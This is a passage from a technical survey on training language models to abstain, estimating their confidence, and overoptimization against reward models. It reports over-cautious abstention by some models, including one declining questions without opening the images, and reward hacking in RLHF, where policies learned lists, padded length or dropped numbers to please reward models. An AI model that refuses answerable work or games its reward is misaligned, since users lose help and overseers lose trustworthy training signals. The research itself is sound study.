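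Gao and colleagues had less success with the same fixed rewards. Their model lost 17 points of accuracy on BioASQ, and in some runs it ended up abstaining on every question, which they call the "abstention trap". The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. After GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the abstentions score about +1.7 and the wrong answers −0.6. These scores are the same whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9, so lowering the reward for abstaining does not help in such groups. Such groups are common early in training, before the model has learned to get more answers right. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

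KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, rewards abstaining with +1 if no answer in the group is right and otherwise penalizes it as much as a wrong answer. Because KARL estimates throughout training which questions the model can answer, it avoids the outdated labels that Zhu and colleagues found. In the first of two training stages, half the data rewards only right answers, so that the model improves before it learns to abstain. When all the first-stage data was of this kind, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage did not reverse this.

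KARL's better balance in the table comes partly from a rule that is more lenient toward guessing. With groups of eight, abstaining has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is below roughly 20 percent, assuming the other seven responses are all attempts and ignoring the division by the spread. Under the fixed rewards, the threshold is 50 percent. The lower threshold would lead KARL to give more right answers and more wrong ones than the fixed rewards would, as happened on all three datasets. KARL still gave fewer right answers than the model trained only on accuracy, by 14 points on Natural Questions, although some of that model's right answers were lucky guesses.

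*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a finer estimate for models that search for information before answering. The reward for abstaining on a question rises as the model's estimated success rate on it falls, and a correction lowers that reward if the model starts to abstain too often. But measuring what a model knows does not always help. When Wei and colleagues combined the fixed rewards of TruthRL with labels from their 256 attempts, TruthRL's average score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model learned.

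### What newer models do

Most of these experiments used small models, and commercial developers combine many kinds of training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Many did not depend on obscure facts; one gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining.

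Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse, by 24 percent on average. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared one model at successive stages of training and found that abstention declined in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. This fits the incentive argument of Kalai and colleagues, since a model trained this way usually earns no reward for abstaining.

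Models still rarely express uncertainty unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 25 percent of wrong answers and 11 percent of right ones, but hedging distinguished the two only slightly better than chance. When a question did not specify its subject, only 6 percent of answers pointed this out or stated an assumption first.

The largest current models differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43. These figures imply that it answered about 24 percent wrong and abstained on only about 9 percent, so it guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it did not answer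 correctly.

By late 2026, its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's ranking, at 79 percent. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, so these models abstained on nearly every question they did not get right. The rate does not measure how many of those questions they could have answered correctly. In the earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

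## Language models with a separate confidence check

A developer can also apply selective prediction to a language model's answers, which keeps the decision to abstain outside the model. A separate step estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the system withholds answers that score below a threshold. But confidence is harder to estimate for free text than for a choice among fixed classes.

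### Four ways to estimate confidence

The simplest confidence estimate to compute uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The model has already computed these probabilities, so averaging their logarithms over the tokens in the answer takes almost no extra computation. But the result depends on wording as well as facts. A model might always place a city in the Netherlands but give "Holland" and "the Netherlands" 50 percent each. Either answer then gets the same low score as a guess between two equally likely countries.

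Another approach is to ask the model. It can state a percentage, though Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, note that such percentages are often too high. A method called P(True) instead shows the model the question with its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" as the next token. Either way, the cost is one short extra query. If z is the difference between the two scores, the calibrated confidence is

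p = σ(α · z + β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and α and β come from answers already marked right or wrong. With z at 2, the uncorrected confidence is 88 percent. If the marked answers show overconfidence and give an α of 0.5 and a β of −0.5, it falls to 62 percent.

A third estimate is the agreement among repeated answers. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, groups sampled answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other, and then computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers name Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten name Canberra, in whatever words, it is 0. Grouping by meaning solves the problem with "Holland", but the method takes a lot of computation. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues drew ten extra answers for every question and then compared their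 meanings.

Probes take little compute to run. Zhang and colleagues' probe, for example, is a logistic regression that uses the model's internal activity at an answer's last token to predict whether the answer is right. But someone must first collect thousands of answers marked right or wrong to fit the probe, and must refit it whenever the model changes.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement is good evidence only if a model's wrong answers vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that do not. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. They then measured how well each estimate separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better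 than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions were:

| Estimate | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

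Semantic entropy's detection score fell from 0.88 to slightly below chance on self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from their definition. When all the samples agree, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, so no right answer can look more certain than these errors, and some look less certain. Probes did better but also lost accuracy, especially when trained on a different kind of question.

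Self-consistent errors matter more as models improve. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers to the same question. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total.

Repeated samples come from the same weights, so checking whether they agree can't reveal a falsehood stored in those weights. A different model may not have learned the same falsehood. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's internal activity, and combined its score with that of a probe on the original model.

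Part of the improvement comes from using a more knowledgeable checker. For answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825, while a probe of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 by itself. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.879, almost no gain over the Llama probe alone. But adding a probe of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored only 0.813 by itself, to Qwen's probe raised the score to 0.845, so a second model helps somewhat even when its probe is weaker.

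### Whether models act on their confidence

A separate check would be less useful if models already abstained when their confidence was low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does this. They asked it 1,000 factual questions with four options each, recorded the probability it assigned to the option it chose, and calibrated these probabilities with temperature scaling. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

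A rise of 0.1 in calibrated confidence cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. At 77 percent confidence, GPT-4o abstained about half the time. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did.

This is only a correlation, since something else could affect both confidence and abstention. Testing for a cause required changing a model's internal activity, so Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred the right answer to abstaining and 25 on which its preference was slight. The difference in average internal activity between the two groups gave them a direction for "more confident". They then added or subtracted this direction while the model answered 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28 percent of these questions. Subtracting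 the direction raised the rate to 66.5 percent, and adding it lowered the rate to 7 percent.

A further analysis attributed 67 percent of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers and 26 percent to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67 percent figure is less informative than it sounds because the model always picked the most probable option, so a large enough shift of probability away from abstaining is itself a decision to answer. The direction also came from comparing answers with abstention, so it may partly represent willingness to answer rather than confidence in being right. The experiment shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that this signal estimates correctness.

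Acting on confidence also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With it, the model got 300 right and 134 wrong, losing 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones. The prompt encouraged abstaining by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. In Gemma, moving the intervention from one extreme to the other raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5 to 93 percent, while accuracy on those answers fell only from 59 to 54 percent. The answers Gemma withheld at the first extreme were therefore nearly as accurate as those it gave.

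If models compare their confidence with a threshold, a developer might be able to set that threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. GPT-4o abstained more when Kumaran and colleagues told it to use a higher threshold, but it was far too cautious. At a stated threshold of only 46 percent, it abstained half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80 percent.

Changing the stated threshold has almost no effect on smaller models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point.

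Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain why the models fail to follow a stated confidence threshold. Moon also told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Training one model to follow stated thresholds did not reliably fix the problem, and adding a single line to the prompt made that model stop abstaining, a weakness that a user could exploit. A threshold applied outside the model doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, though a prompt might still influence the confidence estimate.

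### Abstention training against a filter

A model trained to abstain is hard to compare with one that uses an outside filter because the two rarely answer the same share of questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5 percent of questions with 99 percent accuracy and another that answers 80 percent with 90 percent accuracy. The second model might also reach 99 percent accuracy if it gave only its most confident answers. They therefore set each filter's threshold so that the filtered model answered as many questions as the trained one, and then compared selective risk.

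The experiments paired each of three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with each of three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), making nine pairs. For each pair, the model was trained to abstain with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a 2026 method that adjusts the learning signal for abstaining during training. Filters were also applied to the original model and to a version trained with reinforcement learning only to answer correctly.

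At a given coverage c, a method can reduce errors by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. The selective risk separates exactly into these effects:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate without abstention. G_ans is the net number of answers corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

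Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 23 percent. A trained model that abstains equally well but also corrects five of those 16 errors makes 11 errors, a risk of 16 percent. The trained model looks better at abstaining, although the whole difference comes from better answers.

TruthRL's advantage was mostly of this kind. On average, 84.3 percent of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 59.5 percent for a filter using token probabilities and 84.6 percent for one using semantic entropy. TruthRL still had a lower risk than the semantic entropy filter because it had also learned to answer better.

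The table gives selective risk in percent, averaged over the nine pairs. The last four columns show filters set to the same coverage as the trained method.

| Trained method | Coverage | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
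| TruthRL | 55.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 41.4 | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on the untrained model. TruthRL did better than the filter, but combining accuracy training with a probe matched or slightly beat TruthRL. Across three settings of TruthRL's reward for abstaining, the combination had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, on which the combination's risk was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was lower by an average of 0.3 points. Language models thus show the same pattern as image classifiers, where the benefit of trained rejection came from a better classifier.

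Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, which a developer has to correct for. This happened especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy all got worse at ranking answers. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training.

The filter's main practical advantage is that it gives more control over how cautious the system is. Raising TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 cut coverage abruptly, but further increases had little effect. Across rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine pairs. Wei and colleagues found a stronger effect over the same range, so the amount of control the reward gives seems to depend on the training setup. Even with a stronger effect, each level of caution requires a new training run, whereas a filter needs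 only a new threshold.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested every model and probe on the same dataset, so their comparison shows which method is better on familiar kinds of questions, but not which one stays cautious on unfamiliar ones.

### A learned selector on a changed dataset

Terven and colleagues tested the effect of a change of dataset on one model, Qwen3-14B. They trained and calibrated everything on TriviaQA, then tested on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. A right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention earns 0, so τ is the confidence threshold for answering under Chow's rule.

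The comparison covered a policy trained by reinforcement learning to answer or abstain, a filter using calibrated P(True), and a learned selector. The selector is a copy of the model, fine-tuned separately on 8,000 of the original model's answers to 2,000 questions to judge whether an answer is right. Both the filter and the selector estimate uncertainty explicitly by giving each answer a calibrated confidence, but the selector is trained to do this.

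The table combines results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Scores are average points per 100 questions, and "trained policy" refers to the best of four versions.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Risk | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Trained policy | +0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
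| P(True) filter, uncalibrated | −7.52 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −22.94 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| P(True) filter, calibrated | +2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | +4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and made fewer errors. The difference was largest at the threshold of 0.85, where the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions, both correctly, while the selector answered 21 percent and got 11 percent of those wrong. Refitting the P(True) calibration on the selector's 8,000 training examples did not help, so the gain came from learning to judge answers better rather than from having more labels.

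The trained policies' scores varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not establish whether any of the changes they tried had helped. Each policy run used only 504 questions, while the selector trained on all 2,000, so the comparison shows what each approach achieved with little training, but not that policy training is inferior in general. Training took about two hours for each policy and less than 40 minutes for each selector.

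On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than always abstaining would have. The selector became more cautious, cutting its coverage from 31 to 9.5 percent, but at a threshold of 0.65, 46 percent of its answers were wrong, when at most 35 percent should have been. The chance that it rated a right answer above a wrong one also fell, from 0.85 on TriviaQA to 0.79 on NQ-Open. For P(True), that chance fell further, from 0.78 to 0.65.

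The automatic grader made these failures look somewhat worse than they were because it accepted only answers that matched a listed form. In a check of 150 responses, 40 that it had marked wrong were right. Correcting only those cases raised the selector's NQ-Open score to about −0.4, which is too close to zero to say whether the selector did worse than always abstaining.

### Thresholds with an error guarantee

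The method that Geifman and El-Yaniv used to guarantee an image classifier's error rate also works for text. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies it to any uncertainty score. This version chooses the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping an upper bound on the true error rate below the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

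The choice of upper bound on the error rate affects how cautious the system is. Suppose 1,000 calibration answers pass the confidence threshold and 40 of them are wrong, and the developer accepts a 5 percent chance that the bound is too low. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple formula, adds √(ln 20/2,000) to the observed error rate and gives a bound of 7.9 percent. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact calculation, is about 5.2 percent. If the target is 6 percent, the developer could accept this threshold using the exact bound but not the simple one.

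Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024, using semantic entropy as the uncertainty score. On TriviaQA, with the exact bound and a target error rate of 10 percent, between 8.6 and 9.2 percent of the answers were wrong. Coverage ranged from 52 percent for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to nearly 100 percent for the most accurate, Qwen 2.5 14B. A target of 5 percent was often too strict. For Vicuna 7B, the method found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 random splits of the data.

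Self-consistent errors may be one reason a semantic entropy threshold can fail to reach a target error rate. Semantic entropy can't go below 0, so if 7 percent of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, no threshold can reduce the error rate to 5 percent.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for targets that are barely attainable, because reporting "unattainable" counts as a success. On a set of commonsense questions with a target error rate of 5 percent, the method found a threshold for Vicuna 13B in only 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5 percent. The experiments also tried every calibration score as a threshold without applying the proof's correction for multiple attempts.

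As with images, the guarantee fails if the new questions come from a different source or if the model or its settings change. If users start asking about a less familiar subject, more of the low-entropy answers may be wrong, and the calculation won't detect it. A larger calibration set from the old source doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the old error rate.

Dong and Shinnou did not test such a change, but calibrated thresholds without a formal guarantee have failed in this way. On NQ-Open, the error rate of Terven and colleagues' selector was well above the permitted limit. Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, P(True) scored lower than a prompt telling the model to answer or say "I abstain".

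### Questions without a proper answer

These confidence checks estimate whether an answer is right, but some questions should not get a direct answer. AbstentionBench covers six kinds: questions whose answer nobody knows, those with a false premise, those about events after the model's training, matters of opinion, those with missing details, and those whose intent is unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the missing-detail questions by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems.

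To measure how much reasoning training harms abstention, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention got worse even in math and science, the subjects that such training emphasizes. The reasoning models often invented the missing details and then solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. An instruction listing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, so small differences in the results are unreliable.

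*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often answer problems that have no solution, even though their internal activity reflects whether a solution exists. The failure may therefore lie in how the models use this information. A probe that reads the internal activity might catch unsolvable problems that the model's reply does not reveal.

Reasoning has the same effect in more recent models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 images with instructions for a robot, many of which the robot could not properly carry out. Models in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family abstained less often when given more reasoning effort, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Six models from different developers abstained an average of 41 percent of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6 percent of the time when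 it could refer to more than one object.

By late 2026, some leading models often abstained even when the right answer was available. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, abstention ranged from 0 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 for Astra. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether the choices included a right answer. The small increase is partly understandable, since a model that doesn't know a finding can't tell that it is missing from the list.

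GPT-6 Astra was even more cautious in *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge. On questions about January to September 2026, it said "I don't know" 96.4 percent of the time, and 98.4 percent of its other answers were right. When it had to choose one of the four options, it got 53.8 percent right. Whether it was too cautious depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, answering everything earns 7.6 points per 100 questions and Astra's approach earns about 3.5. If a wrong answer loses four points, answering everything loses 131 points and Astra's approach still earns about 3.3.

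*EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on satellite images, gives clearer evidence of over-caution. On questions about recognizing what an image shows, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39 percent of runs, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. On the recognition questions that required a map, Astra was right 98 percent of the time when it answered, compared with 78 percent for GPT-6 Sol. But Astra abstained in 58.5 percent of runs on those questions, compared with 8 percent for Sol.

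## Search against a learned score

Searching for the highest score is the hardest test of whether a learned score can be exploited, because the search tends to select overestimated options, just as a maximizing policy tends to select actions with inflated Q-values. This happens when engineers use a learned model to look for new designs and when developers train a language model against a reward model.

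### Designs from past measurements

Suppose a laboratory has records of 21,263 superconductors, each described by 86 numbers, along with the temperature below which each one superconducts. It wants a material that superconducts at a higher temperature but can't test candidates during the search. It could train a network to predict the temperature, then use gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the 86 numbers in whatever direction raises the prediction fastest. This search often ends at a design unlike any in the records, with a high predicted temperature but a low true one.

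Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make the search part of the training. At each training step, their method starts from recorded designs and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network. The network then learns to minimize

α · (average score of the designs found − average score of recorded designs) + ½ · (score − measured value)²

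This is the objective of conservative Q-learning (CQL), with designs in place of actions and measured values in place of Bellman targets.

For example, let a design be a single number x. The recorded designs run from 0 to 5, and their measured values rise steadily from 0 to 10. An ordinary network may continue this line past 5, in which case a search that starts at 5 and takes 50 steps of 0.1 ends at 10, where the predicted value is 20. If the true value there is 3, the prediction is 17 too high. Conservative training lowers the prediction at 10, so the line bends downward somewhere beyond the data. The next search stops at the bend, and training lowers the prediction there if it is still too high relative to the recorded designs.

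If α is too small, the overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the search can't move away from the recorded designs. As in CQL, α adjusts automatically to limit how far the average score of the found designs can exceed that of the recorded ones. For designs made of continuous numbers, the limit is half a standard deviation of the measured values.

After training, the final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best recorded designs. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions and with a large enough α, the model does not, on average, overestimate the designs found by the training search. The proof covers only those designs, and a different optimizer, or one that starts elsewhere, could reach designs that training never corrected. In the two tasks where they varied the number of steps, the conservative model's designs stayed good as the search continued, while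 an ordinary model's designs improved and then got worse.

In tests on seven tasks, each method proposed 128 designs per task and was scored on its best one. Conservative models averaged 0.985. An ensemble averaged 0.852 when the search used its mean prediction and 0.829 when it used the minimum, and a single ordinary network averaged 0.750. About half of the conservative models' lead over the ensembles came from one task, choosing the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a simulated hopper.

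The median of the 128 designs is more informative about how often a search goes wrong. The table gives the median's true value on six of the tasks and the average over all seven.

| Task | Best recorded design | Conservative model | Ensemble mean | Ensemble minimum | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.386 | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.476 |
| Four-legged robot "Ant" | 0.565 | 0.519 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.134 |
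| Four-legged robot "D'Kitty" | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.509 |
| Hopper controller | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.243 | 0.222 | 0.092 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.616 | 0.645 | 0.609 |
| DNA that aids protein production | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.601 | 0.598 | 0.593 |
| Average of seven tasks | – | 0.590 | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.464 |

On the two robot-body tasks, the search easily exploited the ensembles, and most of the resulting designs were far worse than the best recorded one. The conservative model's median design was about as good as the best recorded one, perhaps because the search started from that recorded design and barely changed it. On the superconductor and protein-binding tasks, even the single network, with no safeguard, did better than the conservative model, so the pessimism was excessive there. On the hopper task, most of the conservative model's proposals were also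 much worse than the best recorded controller.

The ensembles in this comparison were basic, with no adjustable penalty and no term to keep their members diverse. An and colleagues' robot experiments showed how much such details matter. The results show conservative training beats a plain ensemble when the search space is large, but a tuned ensemble might do better.

### Reward models with a low default

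Language model developers face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Past some point, the scores keep rising but the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values.

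A reward model can also have a cautious default. In fine-tuning experiments, Kang and colleagues found that language models respond to unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that unfamiliar training examples had. They found the same pattern in reward models trained to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Predictions for unfamiliar answers moved toward 1 if all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and toward 0 if they were all wrong. A reward model trained on the wrong examples is conservative, because a policy can't get a high reward from it by inventing facts unfamiliar to the reward model.

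They then applied this to longer texts, training Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and summaries of book and film plots. An automatic fact-checker gave 2 points for each true statement and took away 3 for each false one. It was too slow and expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning, so they trained a reward model to predict its scores.

The standard reward model learned from texts written by GPT-3.5, a stronger OpenAI model. Many of these contained true claims that were unfamiliar to Llama 2, so the reward model learned to associate unfamiliar claims with high scores. The conservative reward model learned from texts written by Llama 2 7B. When Llama 2 writes about something unfamiliar, it usually gets the facts wrong, so most of the unfamiliar claims in this training set had low scores. The table gives the share of claims that were true in each model's texts.

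| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference texts only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Both reward models led to about the same number of true facts, so by this measure the conservative one caused little over-caution. The gain came from fewer false facts. For a plot summary with ten true facts, a share of 0.54 implies between eight and nine false ones, and a share of 0.80 implies two or three.

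But pessimism may not explain the whole gain, because the two reward models were trained on texts from different sources. The policy's texts during training resemble Llama 2's earlier texts more than GPT-3.5's, so they were also closer to the conservative reward model's training data. That model may therefore have been more accurate as well as more cautious. Kang and colleagues found that the standard model greatly overestimated the reward of unfamiliar texts and that the conservative model did not, but we would expect this result from either greater caution or greater accuracy. A cleaner test would use the same texts for both models and change only the labels on the unfamiliar ones, as the experiments with 0 and 1 did, but those experiments did not train a policy against the reward models.

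### Penalties from several reward models

The explicit approach is to train several reward models and penalize answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. If four models give an answer a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2, the mean is 2 and the minimum is −2. The variance is 4, so the penalized score is 0 when λ is 0.5. An answer that all five models score at 1 would rank below this one under the mean but above it under the other two rules.

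To measure true quality cheaply, the researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human judges. It labeled the training comparisons for the smaller reward models, which had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Even with n at 12,500, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with the minimum or the variance penalty. The mean did lead to overoptimization when some labels were reversed. All three rules still outperformed a single reward model, by about 30 percent with clean labels and by up to about 75 percent with partly reversed ones.

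Overoptimization was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but stopped it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced answer quality. A KL penalty discourages every change from the starting model, good or bad, while an ensemble penalty mostly discourages changes that the reward models disagree about. The ensemble therefore gave the same protection with less excess caution.

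A later derivation shows how the three rules are related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from an imagined adversary who can make low rewards more probable but pays a price for each change. The resulting score is

−β · ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each reward model's score and β sets the adversary's price. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near 0 gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty.

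With few reward models, the variance penalty can be far too pessimistic. For the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, with β = 0.25, the full formula gives −1.6, but the variance penalty gives 2 − 4/0.5 = −6, lower than any of the five scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from five models. Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at 71 percent, so a true variance of 4 could easily come out as 1.2 or 6.8.

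### Errors that every reward model shares

A penalty for disagreement works only where the reward models disagree. Coste and colleagues built every model in their ensemble from the same pretrained model, varying only the random initialization of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether this gives enough variety. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

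The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar answers, but they differed on answers that one of them had selected as the best of many. Models from other pretraining runs gave these answers much lower scores than the selecting model did. Models from the same run as the selecting model gave scores closer to its own, so they shared part of its overestimate. Agreement between models from the same run is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good.

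The researchers then formed ensembles of five reward models and used them to pick summaries of online posts. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary was better than one from the starting model. The win rate was 85.3 percent for a single reward model, 87.3 percent for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90 percent for an ensemble from five pretraining runs. How they combined the scores made little difference, though the plain mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum did worse than the other rules. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors, not from using disagreement as a warning.

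Even the more varied ensembles did not stop reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits that every member rewarded:

- An assistant trained to be helpful put about half of its answers in the form of a list. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the human comparisons had this form, and people had preferred them no more often than other answers.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
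- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contain an error but also less informative.

A penalty on disagreement can't detect an error that all the models share. Suppose all five reward models have learned to add 0.1 points per sentence because people slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data. Adding ten sentences then raises every score by one point, so the variance stays the same and the minimum rises as much as the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but too little far from the data. An and colleagues found the same weakness in Q-networks whose slopes were aligned.

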